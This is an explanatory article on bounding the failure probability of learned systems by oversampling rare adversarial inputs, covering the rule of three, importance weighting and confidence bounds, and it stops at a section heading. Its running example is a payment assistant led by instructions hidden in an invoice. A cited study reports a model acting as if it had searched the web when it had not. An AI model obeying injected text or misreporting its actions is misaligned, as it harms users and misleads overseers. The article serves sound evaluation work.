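# Oversampling rare adversarial inputs to bound the failure probability of a learned system

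## Why can ordinary testing not show that a rare failure is rare?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, the controllers of self-driving cars and chat assistants. Nobody can tell from reading such a program what it will do on every input, such as a photograph, a stretch of road or a user's request, so its makers test it. Oversampling rare adversarial inputs is a technique for testing for behaviour that is both very rare and very harmful. The tester gives the system dangerous inputs far more often than they would occur in use, then corrects for the difference. This is necessary because of the arithmetic of ordinary testing, in which the tester draws inputs at the frequencies they will have in use and counts the failures.

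Suppose an assistant reads its users' mail, makes payments for them, and will receive a billion requests over its time in service. Its maker has specified one failure, meaning an outcome that the system must not produce. The assistant must never send a user's money to a stranger because text in the mailbox told it to. Almost all of the requests carry no risk of this. A few are attacks, which are inputs that someone made or chose to cause a failure, such as an invoice with instructions hidden in white type. An innocent but oddly worded request might also trigger such a payment.

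The deployment distribution, P, gives the probability of each input reaching the assistant in use. The failure probability, μ, is the chance that one input drawn from P leads to a failure. A learned system may respond differently to the same input each time, and μ averages over that variation too. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define μ as the expected value of a failure indicator c(X, Z), where X is the input and Z is all the randomness that the tester neither sees nor controls. The expected number of failures in a billion requests is a billion times μ, so if μ is one in a million, about a thousand users lose their money.

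### The rule of three

Suppose the tester draws N inputs independently from P and sees no failure. Each test is clean with probability 1−μ, so all N are clean with probability (1−μ)^N. The tester now picks a small number δ, usually 0.05, and rules out every value of μ under which a clean run would have had a probability below δ. Because 1−μ is never larger than e^(−μ), the probability of a clean run is at most e^(−μN), and this drops below δ as soon as μ exceeds ln(1/δ)/N. The values of μ that remain satisfy

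μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / N.

This is the zero-failure bound, and 1−δ is its confidence level. For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers have used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. They credited the formula to Hanley. By this rule, a surgeon who has cut no bile ducts in 300 operations may still have a true rate of 1 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to series of more than 30 patients. The approximation is already good at N = 30, where the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

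For the assistant, the rule gives these figures:

| Clean tests drawn from P | 95% upper limit on μ | Failures expected in a billion requests if μ is at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

However large the deployment, the maker has to run about three times as many tests as the assistant will receive requests to show by plain sampling that the expected number of failures is at most one.

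Even the 300 million tests in the third row are hard to carry out, because a person or program has to judge each outcome. A person who spent ten seconds on each transcript would need over 400 working years. A program can check whether a payment left an account, but there may be no program that can judge whether advice is harmful. The system's failure probability must also be well below the limit for it to have a fair chance of passing. An assistant with a true μ of exactly 1 in 100 million has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it needs a μ of about 1 in 6 billion.

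Uesato and colleagues give the same arithmetic for a car. They imagine a company for which one accident that is the car's fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car that crashes more often than 10⁻⁸ times per mile is then not worth deploying, and reasonable confidence that it crashes less often takes at least 10⁸ miles of test driving. "At least" is the right phrase. A car that sits exactly at the tolerable rate completes 10⁸ miles without a crash with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, and the rule of three asks for 3 × 10⁸ miles. (Their appendix puts the chance of a clean run of 2/μ tests above 50%. That is a slip, since the limit formula in the same passage gives e⁻², about 13.5%.)

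Machine learning relies on test sets, but these normally measure something common. Hoeffding's inequality, which Uesato and colleagues cite as the standard justification for using them, implies that about 15,000 random examples are enough to be 95% confident that a classifier's true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one. That margin is small enough for an error rate of 8%, but for the assistant it would allow ten million thefts.

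### What the 95% refers to

In the statement "μ is below 1 in 100 million, with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular assistant is that safe. The derivation treats μ as fixed and calculates how likely a test with no failures would be. A tester who applies the procedure to many systems will therefore issue a false limit for at most one in twenty of the systems tested. If a laboratory tests a thousand assistants, each with a μ just above 3/N, about 950 will show a failure and about 50 will pass. The limits issued for those 50 are all false, although the laboratory's error rate across the thousand assistants is the stated 5%.

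A probability about the one assistant at hand requires a prior, a statement of how plausible the different values of μ were before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work this out for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the tester initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the probability that the program survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours, and establishing a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free running. By the same formula, after 300 million clean tests the assistant has about a 23% probability of handling the billion requests without a failure.

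Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has a median time to failure of a million hours. One such prior gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing, so nearly all of the conclusion comes from the prior rather than the test.

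The upper limit is also not an estimate of μ, though people use it as one. If one assistant passes 1,000 tests without a failure and another passes 100,000, their limits differ a hundredfold, even though the tests found no difference between the assistants. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits adopted out of caution can backfire when used in later decisions, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits compounds the pessimism.

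### The older finding from software engineering

Engineers who build computers into aircraft and reactors faced this problem long before learned systems were common. The figure they quote most often is a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. As with the billion requests, a tiny probability matters when there are so many chances to fail.

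In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to observe a failure rate this low. A program that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

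Littlewood and Strigini also looked at ways to shorten the wait. One is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. But the faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so later repairs remove rarer faults and each improves reliability less. In a command and control system they examined, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

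Another way is redundancy. If three separately written versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails only about three times in 10¹² executions. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence allows, as Butler and Finelli report. Checking for independence at the level that matters would again require the same impossible test. The maker of the assistant would wrongly assume independence by putting a filter in front of it and multiplying the two failure rates, because a text that gets past the filter may well also make the assistant fail.

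Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. If an input arrives once a month in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years shrink to 16 days. They set this case aside because a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second. An assistant is closer to the exception, because its maker can run thousands of copies in parallel on recorded requests and can complete three hundred million tests if it has the money. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and denied that they had ever named a fixed numerical ceiling. What a tester can establish in practice depends on the claim and on the confidence demanded for it. Their concern was now whether the test environment, and the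 judge that decides what counts as a failure, are trustworthy enough for such a long test. A judge that misses half of all failures will still miss half of them in 300 million tests.

The rule of three also requires the N tests to be independent draws from P, and more computing does not remove this condition. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A developer who tests on last year's requests gets a limit on the failure probability under last year's P, which may not hold if the requests have changed.

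According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Strigini (2025) was still asking, in the June workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, what regulators should make of expensive analyses that predict accidents will be very improbable and so often turn out to be wrong.

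### Why a red team's results are not a probability

Random draws rarely hit a dangerous input, so developers employ red teams to search for them. A red team is a group of people who act as attackers and try to make the system fail. Suppose a red team works on the assistant for a month and finds forty messages that each make it send the money.

The maker now knows what to repair, and knows that μ is above zero if any of the forty inputs could occur in use, but still does not know how large μ is. The value of μ is the sum, over all possible inputs x, of P(x) times the chance that the assistant fails on x. The red team has found forty inputs on which the assistant is likely to fail, but has not measured P(x) for any of them. The forty messages may be long strings of symbols that nobody outside the team will ever send, or one of them may be a polite sentence that a thousand customers write every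 day. The list also leaves out every failing input that the team did not think of.

If the team tries 5,000 attacks and none succeeds, it cannot use the rule of three to put a limit of 3/5,000 on μ, because that rule requires independent draws from P. The team did not draw its attacks from P, and the attacks probably were not independent either, since people who have an idea tend to try many versions of it. The true μ could be far below 3/5,000, because attacks are rare in deployment, or above it, if the assistant fails on some ordinary request that nobody on the team thought worth trying.

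Software engineers have long distinguished finding failures from estimating how likely they are. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, from operational testing, which aims at confidence that the software is reliable. Operational testing depends on selecting inputs at random from the pattern of actual use, which debug testers tend to ignore. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which reviews methods for testing robots, cars and aircraft in simulation, also treats the two tasks as separate. Any disturbance that breaks the system is enough to show a failure, but estimating the probability of failure requires averaging over a probability model of the disturbances, which a red team ordinarily doesn't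 have.

The maker of the assistant therefore does not know how an input's frequency in the red team's tests relates to its frequency in deployment. Suppose the maker knew that every input that can cause a failure appeared at least k times as often in the tests as in deployment, for some known k. Then a run of independent attacks with no failures would put an upper bound on μ, and that bound would be k times tighter than the one the rule of three gives for the same number of ordinary tests.

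## How does testing attacks more often tighten the bound?

Let Q(x) be the probability that a single test uses the input x. Q is the test distribution, known as the proposal in the sampling literature. The sampler is whatever draws from Q, whether a program, a written procedure or a team of people. Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails on x. The oversampling factor k is the smallest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all inputs on which the system can fail (f(x) > 0).

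One test drawn from Q ends in a failure with probability q, which is the sum of Q(x)·f(x) over all inputs. Inputs on which the system never fails add nothing to this sum. On every other input Q(x) is at least k·P(x), so q is at least k times the sum of P(x)·f(x), and that sum is μ. Hence q ≥ kμ. The chance that N independent draws from Q are all clean is (1−q)^N, which is at most (1−kμ)^N and therefore at most e^(−kμN). From here the reasoning is the same as for the rule of three, and it gives

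μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / (kN).

At 95% confidence, the bound on the failure probability is about 3/(kN), so N failure-free tests drawn from Q give the same bound as kN failure-free tests drawn from P.

Suppose the assistant's maker wants to show that μ is at most 1 in 100 million and has a sampler with k = 10,000. Plain sampling requires 300 million clean tests, but this sampler requires only 30,000. At ten seconds per transcript, one person can read them all in about 83 hours instead of 400 working years.

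The proof holds whatever probability Q gives to harmless inputs, including zero, so the sampler can use more of its tests on dangerous inputs. The proof does require f(x) to be the same in testing as in use, so the system must respond to an attack from the tester exactly as it would to the same attack from a stranger.

### The same bound in reactor testing

Engineers of nuclear protection systems, the computers that shut a reactor down in an emergency, arrived at this formula while worrying about the opposite problem, that their tests might contain too few of some dangerous event. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand. Such a claim holds only if the mix of emergencies in the test matches the mix in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound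 for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the bound that can still be claimed when the two differ.

They divide the emergencies into classes that do not overlap. Class i makes up a share pᵢ of the emergencies in operation and receives nᵢ of the N tests, and the system fails on it with an unknown probability qᵢ. If the system passes every test, they look for the largest overall failure probability, the sum of pᵢqᵢ, at which such a result would still have had a probability of at least δ. Replacing (1−qᵢ)^nᵢ with the slightly larger e^(−qᵢnᵢ) turns this condition into a limit on the sum of qᵢnᵢ, which may not exceed ln(1/δ). In the worst case, all the failures fall in the class with the fewest tests relative to its frequency in operation, which limits the overall failure probability to ln(1/δ) times the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ. Since nᵢ/N is the share of class i under Q, this is the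 oversampling bound, with k as the smallest ratio between a class's share of the tests and its share in operation.

In one of their examples, 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes, give a 95% limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure probability, provided each class's share of the tests matches its real share in use. One class, with an expected share of 0.2%, received only six tests. If its real share is 10.2%, the limit becomes 51 times as high by their formula and 40 times as high by an exact calculation. The remedy is to test the rare class more often than its expected share requires. With 300 extra tests in that class, or 10% more tests overall, an error of ten percentage points in any one class's expected share multiplies the limit by at most 2.3.

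In Bishop and Povyakalo's analysis, unlike in the assistant example, the system can fail on every class of input, so k can never exceed 1. The shares under P and the shares under Q each add up to one, so giving one class more than its share of tests leaves another with less. A factor above 1 is possible only if the tester has grounds for saying that the system cannot fail on some large part of its inputs. For the assistant, these might be the requests during which it cannot make a payment. If it could also fail on ordinary requests that are rarely sampled, the factor of 10,000 would be wrong, however many attacks the sampler produces.

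### Why k cannot exceed 1/μ

Since q is a probability, kμ ≤ q ≤ 1, so k ≤ 1/μ. If an assistant's μ is 1 in 100 million, no sampler can oversample its failures by a factor of more than 100 million.

Rearranging the inequality gives μ ≤ 1/k, so a tester who knows that k is 10,000 knows before running any test that μ is at most 1 in 10,000. The table shows what k implies on its own and what the tests must add to reach a target of 1 in 100 million at 95% confidence.

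| Factor k | Limit on μ that k implies before any test | Clean tests needed | Reading time at ten seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 300 million | over 400 working years |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 3 million | about 4 working years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 2 working weeks |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 0 | none |

A tester in the last row who knows that k is 100 million already knows that the inputs on which the assistant can fail make up at most 1 in 100 million of deployment inputs, which is what the tests were supposed to show. The larger the k a tester claims, the more the conclusion depends on the evidence for k and the less it depends on the tests. An error in k also changes the limit by the same factor. If a tester claims a k of 10,000 and the true value is 100, the 30,000 clean tests support a limit of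 1 in a million, which is 100 times weaker than the one the tester reports.

### When some of the tests fail

A test plan that allows no failures will often reject a system that is safe enough. STAT T&E COE (2013), a centre for test statistics at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, criticises the "three times rule" for this. That rule is the version of the rule of three for hours of running time. It limits how often a bad system passes but doesn't let the tester control how often a good one does. The centre recommends that a good system usually have at least an 80% chance of passing.

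The remedy is to run more tests and tolerate a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard method for such counts, extends the zero-failure reasoning to any number of failures. If a tester sees X failures in N draws from Q, the upper limit on q is the value at which the chance of X or fewer failures is δ. Because μ ≤ q/k, the tester divides that limit by k to bound μ. For rare failures at 95% confidence, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.74 for one failure, 6.30 for two, and 7.75 for three. One failure in 30,000 tests at k = 10,000 gives a limit of 1.6 in 100 million, compared with 1.0 in 100 million for no failures.

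Suppose the assistant is in truth ten times better than required, with a μ of 1 in a billion, and the sampler oversamples every failing input by exactly 10,000. Its chance of passing depends on how many failures the plan allows:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show μ ≤ 1 in 100 million | Chance that this assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

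The tester must choose the row in advance. Suppose a tester plans for 30,000 tests with no failures, sees one failure, and only then decides to extend the run to 47,400 tests. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Tolerating failures also means releasing a system with a known weakness, which nobody does in reactor work. Bishop and Povyakalo note that statistical testing in the safety standard IEC 61508 assumes, among other things, that no failure occurs during the series of tests. If one does, the engineers correct the software and restart the series.

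### Weighting failures when the factor differs between inputs

Dividing by k treats every failure as if the sampler had oversampled it by only the smallest factor, k. The resulting bound is valid but can be far above the true failure probability. Suppose that half of the assistant's μ of 1 in a billion comes from elaborately crafted messages, which the sampler draws a million times as often as they occur in use. The other half comes from oddly worded invoices, which it draws 10,000 times as often. k is still 10,000, but 30,000 tests will now produce about 15 failures, nearly all of them on crafted messages. The Clopper–Pearson limit for 15 failures, divided by k, is 7.7 in 100 million, which is 77 times the true value. The assistant therefore fails the test even though its true failure probability is low enough to pass, because the sampler oversampled crafted messages by much more than k.

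The tester can avoid this by counting each failure at its proper weight. The importance weight of an input is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so a failure on a crafted message counts for one millionth and a failure on an odd invoice for one ten-thousandth. If Cᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 when it is clean, the estimate of μ is the weighted average

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(Xᵢ)·Cᵢ.

This is importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues name as the usual family of methods for estimating the failure probability of a system that rarely fails. It gives the right answer on average because the expected contribution of a single draw is the sum over all inputs of Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) · f(x). The Q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of P(x)·f(x), which is μ. As Uesato and colleagues note, this works for any Q that gives a positive probability to every failing input that can occur under P. This property is called coverage. An input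 that Q omits never contributes to the average, however often it causes failures in use.

The estimate also varies less from one run to the next. The variance of one weighted draw is at most the expected value of its square, w²C. The weight is at most 1/k on every failing input, and the expected value of wC is μ, so the variance per draw is at most μ/k. Plain sampling has a variance of almost exactly μ. Averaging over N draws divides both variances by N, so a tester who oversamples by a factor of k needs at most about 1/k as many tests to reach a given precision.

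An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. In the example, 30,000 draws from Q will most likely include about 15 crafted messages that fail and no failing invoices, since the expected number of failing invoices is only 0.15. The estimate is then 0.5 in a billion, half the true value μ. In about one run in seven, a failing invoice does appear, and a single one raises the estimate to about 3.8 in a billion. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1.3 in a billion, which is larger than μ. Reducing it to a quarter of μ would take about 800,000 draws, compared with 16 billion for plain sampling.

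Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) times the square root of f(x). An input that makes the system fail once in 10,000 attempts should thus be drawn a hundredth as often, relative to its frequency in use, as one that makes it fail every time. If the system always responds the same way to the same input, f(x) is either 0 or 1, and the best Q draws only failing inputs, in the proportions in which they occur in use. Every draw is then a failure with weight μ, so a single test gives the exact failure probability. This sampler reaches the ceiling of k = 1/μ. Nobody can build it without already knowing every failing input and their total probability, but it shows what a practical sampler should approximate.

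A poor Q can do worse than plain sampling. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) note that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. A positive k rules out infinite variance, because the variance cannot exceed μ/k, but if k is below 1, the variance can still be higher than with plain sampling. Suppose the sampler in the example drew the failing invoices a hundred times less often than they occur in use. Each would have a weight of 100, and the variance per draw would be about 50 times that of plain sampling, even though the tester would still see plenty of failures on crafted messages. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that, in tests of driving software, hitting the failure region more often does not by itself improve the estimate.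 The weights must also stay bounded over that whole region. Otherwise, the estimate can be far too low without any of the standard checks detecting the problem.

### Turning a weighted average into an upper limit

The weighted average is an estimate, and a safety claim needs an upper limit with a stated confidence. The Clopper–Pearson method no longer applies directly, because the draws now take many values instead of just 0 and 1. The obvious replacement is Hoeffding's inequality. For draws that lie between 0 and a, Uesato and colleagues give the number needed to be sure, at confidence 1−δ, that the true mean is no more than ε above the measured one:

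N ≥ a²·ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Weighted draws lie between 0 and 1/k, so a is 1/10,000 in the running example. With ε at 1 in 100 million and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 150 million draws. That is 5,000 times as many as the zero-failure bound requires for the same target, and half as many as the rule of three requires without oversampling.

Hoeffding's inequality loses almost all of the sampler's benefit because it uses only the range of the draws. It has to hold even for a quantity that is 0 half the time and *a* the other half, which has a variance of *a*²/4. The weighted draws are almost always zero, and their variance is at most μ/k. With μ at the target of 1 in 100 million, this limit is 2,500 times smaller than *a*²/4.

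Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, faced a similar computing burden with image classifiers. They sample small changes to a picture and ask what fraction of them change the classifier's answer. In one example, they test whether that fraction is below 10%, to within 0.1 percentage points and with 99% confidence. The standard estimation method then needs over 55 million samples, which take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a single network. The number of samples grows with the square of the precision.

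A Bernstein-type inequality avoids this by using the variance as well as the range. One version suits weighted failures well because they are never negative. If the square of each draw has an expected value of at most v, the average of N draws falls short of the true mean by ε or more with probability at most e^(−Nε²/(2v)). For a plain count of failures, v equals μ, and the inequality becomes one of the Chernoff bounds on which Baluta and colleagues build their method. For weighted draws, v is at most μ/k. If the weighted average is zero, the shortfall ε equals μ, so the probability of this result is at most e^(−kμN/2). That probability drops below δ once N exceeds 2·ln(1/δ)/(kμ), which is twice the number of draws that the zero-failure bound requires.

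The methods compare as follows for a target of 1 in 100 million at 95% confidence:

| Method | Draws with k = 10,000 | Draws without oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | 30,000 | 300 million |
| Bernstein type, weighted average zero | 60,000 | 600 million |
| Bernstein type, weighted average at half the target | 240,000 | 2.4 billion |
| Hoeffding, margin equal to the target | 150 million | 15 million billion |

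In the first three rows, the number of draws needed is proportional to 1/(kμ), so a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many draws. In the last row, it is proportional to the square of 1/(kμ), so a target ten times stricter takes a hundred times as many.

When no test fails, the tester should use the zero-failure bound, which is the simplest and tightest of these. The weights help when there are failures and the factors differ widely. For the assistant with 15 failures on crafted messages, the Bernstein-type inequality gives a limit of 2.1 in 100 million, compared with 7.7 in 100 million from counting every failure at the smallest factor.

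### Corrections for the way the test is run

The formulas so far assume that someone notices each failure, that the draws are independent, and that the tester tests a finished system once. Any of these assumptions can be false, but the formulas can be corrected for each.

If the judge catches only a share s of the failures that occur under Q, the probability that a test records a failure is s·q, which is at least s·k·μ. The limit becomes

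μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / (s·k·N).

A judge that misses half of the failures doubles the limit, so the tester needs 60,000 clean tests instead of 30,000 to reach the same limit. Judging a reactor test is easy because every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down, as Bishop and Povyakalo point out. For a failure such as harmful advice, s would be lower and the tester would have to measure it.

The tester can measure s by mixing known failures in among the transcripts. If the judge catches all of 100 independently chosen ones, the rule of three limits its miss rate to about 3% at 95% confidence, so s is at least about 0.97. This second statement has its own 5% chance of being false, so a limit on μ that depends on both statements has up to a 10% chance of being wrong. Making each statement at 97.5% confidence keeps the total to 5%. The known failures must also resemble those the system would produce,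 because a judge may catch every crude theft the tester plants but miss a payment that looks like an ordinary bill.

False alarms do not make the limit wrong, but they can stop a good system from passing. A judge with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 will raise about 30 alarms in 30,000 clean tests. People can review the alarms and dismiss the false ones, but any real failure they dismiss by mistake lowers s.

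Dependence between draws can loosen the limit more. Suppose the tester writes 300 attacks independently and has a program paraphrase each of them 100 times, for a total of 30,000 tests. If all the paraphrases of a message succeed or fail together, the tests give no more information than 300 would, and the limit is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100 million. If they agree only partly, survey statisticians would estimate the effective number of tests as N/(1 + (m−1)ρ), where N is the total number of tests, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. This formula describes variances, so it gives only a rough figure for the chance of a run with no failures. A tester who wants a guaranteed limit should count one test per original message.

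The proof doesn't require the tests to be fully independent. The probability of a clean run is the product, over all tests, of the chance that each test is clean given that all earlier ones were. If every draw gives each failing input at least k times its deployment probability, whatever happened before, then each factor is at most 1−kμ and the bound still holds. A sampler may therefore learn from earlier results, as a red team does, as long as every draw meets this minimum. The paraphrasing program doesn't meet it, because once it starts on one message, it gives every unrelated failing input zero probability for the next 99 tests.

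The system can also create dependence by carrying information from one test to the next. Baluta and colleagues treat their trials as independent because the networks they study keep nothing from earlier trials. Bishop and Povyakalo do so because engineers reset a protection system after each shutdown. If an assistant remembers past conversations, its tester has to restore the same starting state before every test. When some doubt about independence remains, a tester can include it in a Bayesian assessment, as Salako and Zhao (2022) do in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, and derive conservative confidence limits from a run without failures.

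The last correction is to draw a fresh set of inputs after a repair. Suppose the assistant fails on test 12,000 and its maker retrains it until it handles that input correctly. Running the same input again shows only that the retraining worked on that input. The 11,999 inputs that the old version passed are no longer fair draws from Q, because they exclude one that the old version failed, and the new version probably shares most of the old one's weaknesses. The maker also has to recheck the factor k, because its definition refers to the inputs on which the present version can fail, and a repair can make it fail on new inputs.

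Each new round of testing is also another chance for a bad system to get through by luck. Imagine that every version has a μ just above the limit, so that each has a 5% chance of a clean run. Over five rounds, the chance that at least one version passes is 23%. To keep the total at δ over r rounds, the tester gives each round an allowance of δ/r, and the limit after a clean round is

μ ≤ ln(r/δ) / (kN).

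For five rounds, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.6, and each round needs about 46,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. Ten rounds need 53,000 each, and a hundred need 76,000 each. The increase is modest because it grows only with the logarithm of r, the number of rounds. A round also ends at its first failure, so bad versions use up few tests. For example, a version that fails on one draw in a thousand will take a thousand draws on average to produce a failure.

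The maker has to fix r beforehand. A maker who cannot say how many repairs there will be can give half of δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. The fifth round then needs about 65,000 clean tests. The same correction applies to a developer who tests several candidate systems and releases whichever one passes, because five candidates have as many chances of a lucky run as five repaired versions of one system. The calculation must include unsuccessful attempts even if the report omits them.

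The corrections multiply. Suppose the maker allows five rounds, has a judge that catches 90% of failures, and draws attacks that are dependent enough to halve the effective number of tests. Each round then takes about 102,000 clean tests at k = 10,000. Under the same conditions, plain sampling would take about a billion per round.

### From a failure probability to a number of failures

If μ is at the limit of 1 in 100 million, the expected number of thefts over the assistant's billion requests in service is still ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

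If a system will receive M inputs, showing that the expected number of failures is at most one requires about 3M/k clean tests. For the assistant, plain sampling would require 3 billion tests, but k = 10,000 reduces that to 300,000, which is practical when a program judges the results. Showing that there is at least a 95% chance of no theft at all requires about 5.8 million clean tests, because μ must be no more than about 5 in 100 billion if failures occur independently.

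The figures also depend on what counts as one input. Suppose a billion requests arrive in 50 million conversations, and the tester samples whole conversations. A limit of 1 failure in 100 million conversations then means at most half an expected failure in total, compared with ten if the same limit applied to each request. Each test is longer and costs more, but it can reveal an attack spread over several messages.

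The expected number of failures also doesn't determine how they are distributed. Ten expected thefts may mean about ten separate thefts, or a 1% chance that a single working attack reaches a thousand users. Both cases have the same μ and the same limit, but a company or a regulator may well consider the second much worse.

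## Where does the known factor come from?

A tester who claims that k is 10,000 has to know how many times more often the sampler draws each input than it occurs in deployment, and which inputs the system can fail on. Testers have three ways to get the ratios. They can filter recorded traffic with known probabilities, write down probability models of both distributions, or measure how common attacks are in deployment and test them as a separate group. None of these methods shows which inputs the system can fail on, and without a separate argument for that, k cannot exceed 1.

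### Filtering recorded traffic

Suppose the assistant's maker has a log of 300 million past requests and treats them as draws from P. A cheap program reads each request x and keeps it for testing with probability r(x). If R is the share of all requests that the program keeps, the kept requests follow the distribution Q(x) = P(x)·r(x)/R. The oversampling ratio is then

Q(x)/P(x) = r(x)/R.

P(x) has cancelled, so the maker knows the ratio for every request without knowing how probable any request is.

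Suppose the program flags 1 request in 10,000 as suspicious and keeps all of those, plus a random 1 in 10,000 of the rest. It keeps about 30,000 flagged and 30,000 unflagged requests, so R is 1 in 5,000. Each flagged request has a ratio of 5,000 and each unflagged one a ratio of 0.5. If the assistant can fail only on flagged requests, k is 5,000, and 60,000 clean tests bound μ at 1 in 100 million. If it can also fail on unflagged ones, k is 0.5, and the same tests bound μ at only 1 in 10,000.

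Even in the good case, the maker needed 300 million requests, as many as plain sampling would have taken. Filtering never needs fewer requests than plain sampling, because r(x) cannot exceed 1, so k cannot exceed 1/R, and N tests use up at least kN logged requests. Filtering does save the work of running the assistant and judging the outcome, so it is worthwhile when reading a request takes much less work than testing the assistant on it. Uesato and colleagues choose r(x) with a learned predictor of failure.

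The same cancellation can correct a sample after it has been drawn. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied a program that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next. A classifier is meant to reject any continuation that injures a character, and the program tries again until one is accepted. People labelled 100,033 random continuations from before this filter. The filtered system produces continuations at different frequencies, because a violent scene leads to many retries, and each retry gives the classifier another chance to miss an injury. Ziegler explained in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the team could reweight this sample to evaluate four versions of the classifier, whereas fresh samples would have needed four times as many labels. In a correction of this kind,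 each accepted continuation is weighted by 1 divided by the share of that scene's continuations that the classifier accepts.

Filtering assumes that the log is a sample from P. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested new models on a uniform sample of about 1.3 million recorded ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. The paper lists skewed sampling with a correction as future work for failures too rare to appear in such a sample. The log excludes temporary chats, business accounts and all conversations with file attachments. If the assistant's log had the same gap, hidden instructions in an attached invoice would never reach the filter, whatever r(x) was.

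The other assumption is that the system behaves in the test as it does in use. This caused Williams and colleagues more problems than the choice of conversations did, and most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. For example, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of the model using its web browser as a calculator and acting as if it had searched, but the real rate was 35.2. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

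Testers outside the company have no such log, so they need a stand-in. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Failure rates on a sample of about 100,000 of them were within a factor of roughly three of the real rates on average. For the six kinds of failure most connected with tool use and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, which is a problem for anyone testing an assistant that makes payments. If a failing input is c times as likely under the real P as under the stand-in, the ratio for that input is c times smaller than the tester believes. Sheahan and Carroll compared whole categories of failure, so their factor of three can't be used to estimate c for a single rare attack.

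### Writing down both distributions

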